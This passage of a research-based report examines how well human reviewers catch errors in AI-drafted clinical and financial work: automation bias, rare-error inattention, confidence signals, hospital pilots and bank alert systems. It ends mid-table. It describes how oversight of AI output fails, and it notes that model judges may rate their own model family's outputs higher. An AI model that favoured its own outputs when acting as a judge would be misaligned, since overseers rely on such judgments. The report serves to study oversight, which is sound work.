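The last row of the table comes from *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026). Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, they could see diagnoses suggested by an AI assistant; in the others, the assistant ran hidden in the background. When the hidden assistant was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong first diagnosis 39% of the time. When they could see its wrong suggestions, the rate was 56%, but the difference was not statistically significant. If these figures are typical, much of what looks like automation bias occurs because people and software find the same cases difficult. Biro's physicians may have missed some errors for this reason, and telling them to trust the drafts less wouldn't have helped them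 catch those errors.

Good evidence nevertheless shows that wrong AI advice makes people less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked unaided.

Experience offers some protection against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases and found that the odds of this bias were about 91% lower at the higher level of training. But Dratsch's very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the grades wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an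 AI or a human expert. Hiding that software wrote a draft would therefore probably not make reviewers more critical.

### Attention when errors are rare

Reviewers in these experiments saw far more errors than they would at work. The error rate was 22% in Biro's study, 30% in the main part of Dratsch's and 50% for the physicians in Lahore who got flawed advice. In the invented hospital group, 2% of all drafts and 8% of flagged drafts are faulty.

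People are more likely to miss what they rarely see. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and have documented it in visual search tasks, such as looking for a particular object in a cluttered image. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains how it affects people who label data, such as those looking for rare abnormal blood cells. As positive cases become rarer, labellers answer "negative" more readily. Everyone doing the same work sees the same low rate, so their errors become correlated, and adding more labellers doesn't average them out. A second nurse reviewing the same queue of mostly sound drafts may therefore miss the same faults as the first.

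Attention can also fade quickly after an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people who oversaw AI agents' work, some of which had defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants fixed these hidden defects in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers treat the effect as suggestive. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident in the result, and seeing the previous round's outcomes did not correct this. Those who caught one tended to take longer and pause more without typing.

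One possible remedy is to mix known errors into the queue and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. According to the labelling study, feedback tasks can change how common errors seem, even if the real rate stays the same. Reviewers would then probably flag sound drafts more often too. If attention really fades after one or two sound drafts, a few planted errors a month would be enough to track the detection rate but hardly enough to raise it. The clinic also needs a reliable way to stop planted errors from reaching patients.

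### Lending and hiring

The largest experiment here concerns decisions rather than drafts. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who worked mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources, for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

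The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game in which they received money and chose how much to return, so that the performance of these "applicants" was known. The bankers then chose whom to lend to from 12 pairs of applicants and earned money according to how much one of their choices repaid. A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. None of the models was a language model.

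The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they favoured women somewhat. This preference disappeared with the fair model, but they favoured men with the generic model, which also led them to discriminate against Italians.

Even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, but their overrides of the biased model weren't enough to cancel its influence.

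A bank might see a high override rate as evidence of independent oversight, even if staff override good recommendations as often as bad ones. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough and that organisations should monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

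The experiment doesn't show how often the bank's investigator would notice that "no explanation" contradicts a note in the file. Biased recommendations may also be harder to recognise as errors, because each can look reasonable on its own and the bias shows only across many. Another financial experiment, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), involved one of Germany's largest savings banks, but it tested how customers respond to advice from a human working with AI, not whether the human corrects the AI.

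### Warnings and confidence signals

Warnings alone don't seem to work well. Gaudeul's participants were warned about the generic model, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even though they had been told the system was unreliable. A general warning applies equally to every output, so it doesn't help reviewers decide which ones to check.

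In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether a signal for each case could help reviewers catch errors. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations, and an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour for each case. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

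The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be very small or quite large. Because the physicians saw both signals together, the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

The result is encouraging for displayed response scores, but only if the scores are right. Other models may easily detect an error that researchers inserted on purpose. They are less likely to flag an error that they would make themselves, and the faulty draft would then get a green light. Reviewers might be more likely to miss such an error, just as the breast-cancer readers found fewer of the cancers that the software had failed to mark. Before a clinic shows nurses a traffic light, it should test how often they catch faulty drafts marked green as well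 as those marked red.

### Explanations and evidence

Another approach is to have the model explain its answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one image. One group worked without AI. The other three saw either GPT-4's single best diagnosis, its list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or its step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

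| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis) | 80% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed when the explanation was also wrong | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step format produced a statistically significant improvement over no AI. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better able to judge the model's reasoning. The last row of the table only partly supports this explanation, because radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of the gain must have come from other sources, including GPT-4's greater accuracy when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format still did better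 in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's answers were correct. But when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the explanations had no significant effect.

Radiologists did worst with the list of five, perhaps because it looked complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing several named options may stop radiologists from thinking of others. If so, a bank should be careful about giving its investigator a list of possible explanations for the cash deposits, because the list might omit the trade fair.

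Sánchez argues that a model's explanations can persuade without being accurate. But placing the relevant passage of the record beside each claim should help, because reviewers can then check the claim more easily, and people defer more to AI when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The coloured changes that helped the ophthalmologists notice misapplied instructions also suggest that such aids work, though there were only five cases. Highlighting can also draw attention away from whatever isn't highlighted. A link from "no explanation" to the note about the trade fair would make the error in the bank's narrative obvious, but the software can't highlight a cardiologist's letter that it never retrieved.

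### Judging first, or reviewing afterwards

Some researchers recommend that people form their own view before they see the AI's. Sánchez includes this in his description of well-calibrated reliance, which he presents as a framework rather than an experimental finding. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. Forming a view first may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them ignore good advice too.

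Writing an answer before reading the draft also takes time. The ophthalmologists needed 52 seconds to write an answer and 28 to review a draft, so the draft would save them no time if they had to do both. It would be quicker for the nurse to list, before she opens the draft, which facts about this patient could make the usual answer dangerous. That might make her think of blood thinners without having to write a full reply, but this is untested.

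*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE with added guardrails. It interviews the patient but isn't allowed to give individual medical advice. A primary care physician reviews the consultation afterwards and must authorise any diagnosis or treatment decision before the patient receives it. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, although the physician doesn't have to be present during the conversation.

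The researchers tested the arrangement in randomised, simulated text consultations. Two comparison groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of primary care physicians, interviewed patients under the same restrictions as AMIE. The overseeing physicians strongly preferred AMIE's consultations, which were also better than those of both groups. This supports using AMIE to prepare cases for review, but it doesn't show that physicians would notice AMIE's errors, and a well-organised consultation might make them less suspicious. The comparison clinicians also had to withhold advice they would normally give, so the test may not have shown them at their best.

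### Why better results with AI don't measure error catching

People with AI often do better than people alone. In Cusacovich's study, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with an AI assistant and 62.3% without it, though the paper's affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Larger trials have tested software that marks suspicious areas in images. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the higher detection rate probably did not come with many more missed cancers.

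This is strong evidence in favour of using that software. It doesn't mean that the radiologists caught its mistakes. The overall accuracy of a person reviewing AI output is

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × d,

where a is the AI's accuracy, d is the detection rate, and s is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The formula assumes that reviewers who notice an error also correct it properly. Suppose people working alone are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time:

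| Reviewer | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs spoiled (s) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Catches most errors, spoils nothing | 60% | 0% | 96% |
| Catches most errors, spoils a few outputs | 60% | 5% | 91.5% |
| Catches most errors, spoils more outputs | 60% | 10% | 87% |

All four do better than people alone, including the one who approves everything. The last reviewer catches 60% of the errors and still ends up less accurate than the first. Final accuracy can therefore rise because the AI is good, even if the reviewer adds nothing or makes things worse.

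People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In Spitzer's experiment, the model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists.

Final accuracy is a fair reason to adopt the AI, since patients arguably care about that and not about who deserves credit for it. But an organisation that relies on reviewers to catch the remaining errors needs to know d, because a reviewer who approves everything costs money and provides no protection if a model update makes the drafts worse. If the bank tests its investigators with planted errors, it should also count how many sound narratives they spoil, to learn s as well as d.

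## Records from hospitals and clinics

Hospitals rarely plant errors in live work, so their records seldom show what share of errors reviewers catch. They do show how often clinicians use AI drafts when real patients are waiting, how much they change, and how they respond to alerts. The role of the human and the object of the scoring vary between uses:

| Use | Where the human stands | What gets scored |
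|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | A clinician sends every reply | How often clinicians use and edit drafts |
| Consultation notes and letters | A clinician signs the text | Single sentences or facts, mostly in research |
| Checks on clinicians' decisions | The clinician decides and the software comments | The clinician's own record |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | A physician approves each renewal at first and checks it afterwards later on | Agreement between software and physician |
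| Reports that prepare a consultation | A specialist reads the report, then sees the patient | Consultation time and the resulting notes |

### Replies to patients

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, cover 23 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used invented or archived messages. In the live pilots, clinicians could start from the draft or from a blank page, and they mostly chose the blank page. Three pilots with GPT-4 reported how many drafts staff used:

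| Drafts generated | Staff | Share of drafts used |
|---|---|---|
| 21,323 | 119 nurses, medical assistants, physicians and other prescribers | 12% |
| 9,621 | 162 staff in primary care and gastroenterology | 20% |
| 10,178 | 27 physicians, later joined by 17 nurses | 17.5%, later 35.8% |

In the third pilot, a better prompt reduced the number of thumbs-down ratings but didn't increase use. Use rose only in the follow-up period, after nurses had joined, perhaps because nurses get more questions that suit a standard answer.

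Clinicians in that pilot used 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In Biro's simulation with planted errors, seven to nine of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. The live pilot's figure suggests that clinicians rarely approved drafts wholesale, at least with these early drafts. But clinicians who can ignore a draft will mostly use the ones that look right, as the ibuprofen reply does.

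The pilots also provide little evidence that drafts save time. Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies by primary care physicians in a 2024 study that Hu and colleagues summarise. Some physicians got drafts immediately, some got them later, and others worked without them. Physicians with drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. They often kept the draft's pleasantries and rewrote its substance. The pilot with 162 staff found no change in reading or writing time, although staff reported feeling less burdened.

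The longer reading times alone don't show whether the physicians were checking the draft against the chart, which could be good for safety, or reading a wordy draft that they then discarded.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, similarly found low use, edits to nearly every draft, and inconsistent time savings in 35 studies published up to 2025. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are best treated as historical. Clinicians may well use more of the drafts that current models write, which would make careful reading more important.

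### What the Dartmouth study observed and what it inferred

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of patient messages, is based on 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their clinicians at a rural US health system from 2020 to 2024. Clinicians had written the replies themselves. The researchers trained models on most of the exchanges, had various models draft replies to other messages, and estimated how much a clinician would have to change. The hospital did not allow the models to draft live messages.

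Dartmouth's own news article, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, calls the work the first large-scale study of a portal "that uses AI to draft responses". The article is easy to misread because the study did not time doctors editing drafts, which the article lists as future work.

To estimate how much editing the draft would need, the researchers used a small language model as a judge to match each sentence in the clinician's reply with content in the draft. The clinician would have to add any reply content that had no match and delete the unmatched parts of the draft. The judge's matching decisions agreed with those of human annotators in 96% of cases, but the test set had only 50 examples.

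The headline result is that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25–26%. The score behind this figure is roughly

2 × M / (R + D),

where R is the number of sentences in the clinician's reply, D is the number in the draft, and M is the number that match. If nothing matched, the clinician would delete D sentences and write R new ones. Each match saves one deletion and one addition. The 26% is therefore a saving compared with replacing a useless draft, and a clinician who starts from a blank page has nothing to delete.

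The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of the clinicians' content, but only 20% of what it wrote matched theirs. At those rates, if a clinician's own reply would have ten sentences, the model's draft would have about 21. The clinician would delete 17 of them and write six, which saves time only if reading and deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter of the time it takes to write one. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses in Dartmouth's article that drafts help substantially once physicians edit less than 30% of the content.

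The 26% also comes from 100 partly synthetic messages. The researchers asked paid clinicians to answer them as they would with unlimited time. On 300 replies that clinicians had actually sent, the best method for the smaller models scored 15%, compared with 20% for the best method on the synthetic set. For privacy reasons, Seegmiller and colleagues did not run the commercial models on the real messages.

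One of the study's findings bears directly on the ibuprofen question, since asking about the patient's medicines is what would reveal the blood thinner. Without special training or prompts, the smaller models asked about medicines in 5% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 30% of replies. The models proposed treatment in 82% of drafts, against 19% for clinicians. The clinicians' 30% is an average over three sets of replies. The paid clinicians who answered the synthetic messages had a separate box to fill in for each type of content, and they asked about medicines 79% of the time. In the replies sent to real patients, the figure was 2%. The models therefore ask about medicines less often than clinicians would with enough time, but about as often as clinicians do on a busy day.

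### Notes and letters

Errors in a consultation note can stay in the record for years. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough counts of such errors. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and procedures. Fifty doctors helped label the notes on a platform called CREOLA. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. No clinician corrected the notes first, so the error counts describe what a reviewer would receive.

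| | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

An error was major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. The two percentages have different bases because a note can omit only what somebody said in the consultation. Both percentages make the notes look safer than they were. In total, there were about four major errors for every five notes, or about 16 a day for a doctor who signs 20 notes a day.

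Unsupported statements were rarer than omissions but more often major. Thirty per cent of the unsupported statements were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Major ones appeared most often in the treatment plan. The doctor who was in the consultation has a fair chance of noticing a contradiction, at least on the same day, but a colleague who reads the note a month later does not.

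The researchers then graded the possible harm from major errors on a five-level scale based on safety rules for medical devices. The scale runs from a minor injury with quick recovery to the death of several patients. With these grades, a hospital can accept a prompt that causes a few more trivial errors if it prevents dangerous ones.

Changes to the prompt had large effects in both directions. These are the numbers of errors in 25 notes before and after three changes:

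| Change | Major unsupported statements | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed template and style rules, with "unknown" for missing information | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Style rules and fixed headings for structured notes | 4 → 3 (major and minor) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

Extracting the facts first made the notes far worse, even though it sounds like a safeguard. A hospital could easily make this mistake if it changes a prompt without counting errors again. The improvements are less certain than they look, because the researchers tuned and tested the prompts on the same transcripts, and a fall from four errors to one could be luck. Asgari and colleagues compare their best results favourably with an earlier study, which found an average of one error and four omissions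 per human-written note. The comparison is rough because different people counted those errors.

There is less evidence on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up. The review *Large language models and artificial intelligence for generating, simplifying, and enhancing outpatient clinic letters* (Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues, 2026) found only seven studies of AI-written or AI-simplified letters. Information fidelity, the share of content the letters preserved, ranged from 10% to 100%. Five studies used invented cases, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

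One of the seven studies in the review tested a commercial scribe, Heidi, on four scripted dermatology consultations. Heidi's letters scored 85% for fidelity, compared with 92.6% for ChatGPT-4o's and 58.8% for letters written by humans. The low human score probably reflects how much doctors leave out, and some of that may be deliberate. Other studies found errors that a completeness score wouldn't reveal. Models invented dates for removing a plaster cast, and ChatGPT described every complication of cosmetic surgery as "rare", including the common ones. None of the seven studies measured how many such errors doctors correct before they sign.

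### When the model checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians write the record and a language model checks it, which reverses the usual arrangement. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system developed.

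In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They did so in about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice. The second version, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background whenever a clinician leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. It returns one of three alert levels:

- **Green:** a check mark, which means that the model found no concern.
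- **Yellow:** a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues. She can still leave her decision unchanged.

Much of the work went into keeping the alerts tolerable. Early versions showed a red alert whenever part of the patient's history was missing, which happened constantly, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red for missing vital signs. In testing, acknowledging one alert could trigger another check and another pop-up. When many clinicians used the system at once, responses slowed so much that the advice arrived too late, and engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds.

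From January to April 2025, a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics saw the alerts. For the others, the software computed alerts but didn't show them (*shadow mode*). The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

At first, the alerts made little difference. Clinicians who saw them and clinicians who did not both left 35–40% of visits "in red", meaning that at least one final alert was red. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, judged them mostly sound, and started a campaign in which respected colleagues coached the others, training sessions used real cases where an alert had improved care, and each clinician learned how her own rate compared with her peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

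A panel of 108 physicians rated 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with alerts made fewer errors of every type:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after the campaign began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first month's figures for diagnosis and treatment are compatible with no effect. The campaign probably explains much of the later improvement, but the software also became faster and clinicians had more practice, so the study can't show how much the campaign contributed.

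These are relative reductions from a high starting point. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The alerts prevented many errors and left far more in place. They also show how little a favourable score can guarantee:

| Final alert | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
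| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colours ranked visits in the right order, but physicians found an error in a third of the treatments marked with a green check. The colours had no clear relation to errors in the choice of tests. A clinic that reviewed only red cases would miss many errors.

The study's physician reviewers agreed only modestly on what counts as an error, with a kappa of 0.22–0.29. They didn't know which clinicians had seen alerts, so their disagreement probably added more noise than bias. They saw only the written record, so part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better documentation. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had alerts did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda's safety reports contained no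 case in which the advice caused harm. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The physicians' figure is safer to rely on because model judges may give higher scores to outputs from their own model family.

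Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group that saw them and hardly changed in the other group. But the tenth of clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end, despite the coaching. A few may have stopped reading the alerts, which an average can hide.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

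*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. The software comes from Doctronic. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software may renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

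The agreement reduces review in phases. According to Healthesystems, for the first 250 patients, a human is in the loop: a physician reviews renewals before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, licensed clinicians audit every decision afterwards. A third and final phase follows. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician at any point.

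Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described results from the pilot's first five months. The pilot was still in its first phase at the time. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician.

Agreement of 91% means that physicians would have decided differently on about one recommended renewal in eleven. If this rate held in the second phase and each of the 1,000 patients had one request, the software would send about 720 renewals to pharmacies, and reviewers would later object to around 65 of them. Some objections would concern harmless matters, but others might come after the patient had taken the drug for weeks.

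The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic and knew what the software had recommended, so they may have agreed too readily. The state has started an independent review. Even perfect results in the first phase would prove little about rare harms. If 180 of 250 patients got a renewal and none was harmful, the true rate of harmful renewals could still be as high as about 1.7%, by the rule of three.

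Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the AI prescription-renewal pilot. The state's AI office answered that a physician still reviews every recommendation in the first phase, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That is a good answer for now, but the pilot is meant to end physician review of every recommendation. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) adds that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

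In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. It weighs the advantages of access against how little information clinicians often have when they renew a prescription. The comparison with clinicians is fair, but it doesn't protect a patient whose other medicines are missing from the information available to both the software and the physician, as in the ibuprofen case.

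### Do physicians copy what the software writes?

Physicians and software may agree often because both are right or because the physicians have adopted the software's view. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from a randomised trial in western China. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, to do so with help from staff, or to go straight to the specialist. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading a report. Consultations took 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't used it.

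The researchers then trained a classifier to tell from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot. It did little better than guessing, which suggests that the specialists did not routinely copy the chatbot's text. The notes also contained similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments with and without the chatbot.

This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, with two reservations. The specialists saw the report on the patient's phone, which the researchers arranged to prevent copying, whereas a nurse who finds a finished reply in her own text box could copy it far more easily. The classifier would also fail to detect a specialist who adopted a wrong diagnosis from the report but described it in her own words.

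Tao and colleagues also compared the reports with the notes. The two disagreed in only 2.8–5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the note, but in more than a fifth of cases the specialist had written nothing to compare. When the specialist had written something, it matched the report at least 92% of the time, although a report could list up to three diagnoses and the specialist needed to agree with only one. Without planted errors or an independent diagnosis, nobody can tell how often both were wrong.

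### What the logs cannot show

Hospitals will mostly have to judge their reviewers from the logs that their software already keeps. Every common entry has at least two explanations:

| Log entry | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sent unedited | The draft was correct | The clinician didn't read it |
| Heavily edited | She corrected an error | She changed the tone and missed the error |
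| Draft not used | She saw that it was wrong | She never opened it, so nobody learned of the fault |
| Alert left in red | She had a good reason to disagree | She clicked it away |

Edit distance, which counts how many characters or words someone changed, is a common measure in these studies. Like the ophthalmologists' edit rate, it counts safety corrections and style changes together. Suppose one nurse changes 30 words in the greeting and closing of the ibuprofen reply, and another adds a ten-word warning, "Do not take ibuprofen if you take a blood thinner." The first nurse's edit distance is three times as large, although the second nurse's edit may have prevented a serious bleed.

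The Dartmouth study shows how much of the editing can be stylistic. Seegmiller and colleagues had three experienced clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated each one's reply as a draft for the others. By the researchers' measure, a colleague's reply would have reduced editing by only 24%, slightly less than the best model's draft. Clinicians differ in what they ask, what they explain and whether they mention warning signs, so the remaining editing doesn't mean that three-quarters of the colleague's reply was wrong.

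A hospital can get more from its logs if it classifies edits by their consequences. Asgari's test for errors works for edits too: could the patient's diagnosis or treatment have changed if the clinician had left the text alone? The hospital can then combine these corrections with an audit of what it sent. Suppose clinicians send 1,000 replies based on drafts, and 30 of their edits correct a major error. Auditors check a random 200 of the sent replies against the full records and find major errors in four. This suggests that about 20 remain in all 1,000, so the drafts originally contained about 50, and the detection rate is

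30 / (30 + 20) = 60%.

The estimate is rough, because four errors in 200 replies could easily have been one or nine. It is also too high if the auditors themselves miss errors.

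## Records from banks, insurers and advisers

Banks and insurers publish much less than hospitals about how their staff review AI output, and a good part of what exists comes from the firms themselves or from companies that sell them software. Most of these accounts cover time saved, alerts confirmed or user satisfaction, and they rarely include how many faulty drafts reached a reviewer or how many of those the reviewer corrected.

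### Drafting suspicious-activity reports

Naik and colleagues describe Co-Investigator AI, which does the same job as the bank's software in the running example. The system first condenses and masks the data and ranks the likely crime types. A planning agent then chooses which specialised agents to run, such as those that look for unusually fast payments or risky countries. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists. A writing agent turns the findings into a draft. A validation agent, which combines an LLM judge with fixed rules, checks the draft against the transaction data and the other agents' findings. It flags mismatches and omissions for the investigator, who edits the draft before the bank files it.

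Naik and colleagues split the work this way because a simpler method had failed. When they gave raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, the drafts were fine for simple cases. In cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, the models invented interactions and transactions, even when told to add nothing. Correcting these drafts took all the time the models had saved.

If an earlier step had dropped the owner's note about the trade fair, the validation agent would approve the statement "no explanation" because it reads the same incomplete file as the writer. Any other check that relied on that file would have the same problem.

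According to the paper's conclusion, the drafts were 70% complete on average and the time saved was around 61%. Both figures come from the opinions of six investigators at a global fintech company, who rated the drafts from 1 to 5, and not from timing or counting anything. The average rating was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency, and dividing by five gives 70% and 61%. By this method, even the lowest possible efficiency rating would count as a 20% time saving. If a rating of 1 counted as 0% and a rating of 5 as 100%, the averages would be 63% and 52%.

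The ratings show that experienced investigators considered the drafts a reasonable starting point. A bank that wants to know how much time it would save has to measure it, because the work varies so much. FinCEN estimates that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 and 315 minutes, so a 61% saving, if real, could mean 15 minutes or more than three hours. The evaluation also didn't count the errors that the validation agent or the investigators caught.

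### Sorting alerts at OCBC

The most detailed account by a bank is *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes how OCBC in Singapore looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and quickly pass it on. A conventional statistical model uses 280 features, such as the ratio of money coming in to money going out, to score 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week. Three analysts can investigate about 100 of them. The bank therefore set the routing threshold at a probability of 0.8, which gave the best balance of precision and recall in testing and keeps the queue within the analysts' capacity.

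A language model handles only the cases whose scores cross the threshold. It receives the ten features that contributed most to the customer's score and writes a short explanation for the analyst, who decides what to do. No customer faces action without a human decision, but people review fewer than 1% of the scored cases.

The previous system, a set of fixed rules, produced 211 alerts a month, and analysts confirmed 61% of them. The new system produced 302, and they confirmed 89%. Confirmed money mules therefore rose from about 129 a month to about 269, a large improvement, though this is based on a single month of use. Some of the increase may come from analysts agreeing with the software, because they saw its score and explanation before they decided.

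The number of mules that the system misses is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 82%, but they calculated it from reviewed cases. Suppose the model scores 25,000 cases in a week and analysts review 100, of which 89 are mules. If only 0.5% of the other 24,900 are mules, the system has missed about 125 and its recall is 42%. To estimate how many it misses, the bank would have to investigate a random sample of low-scoring cases. Even if it investigated 300 and found no mules, the rule of three would still allow up to about 249 among the unreviewed cases.

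OCBC tested three language models as writers of the explanations. Evaluators who didn't know which model had written which text rated explanations of 20 alerts from 1 to 5:

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
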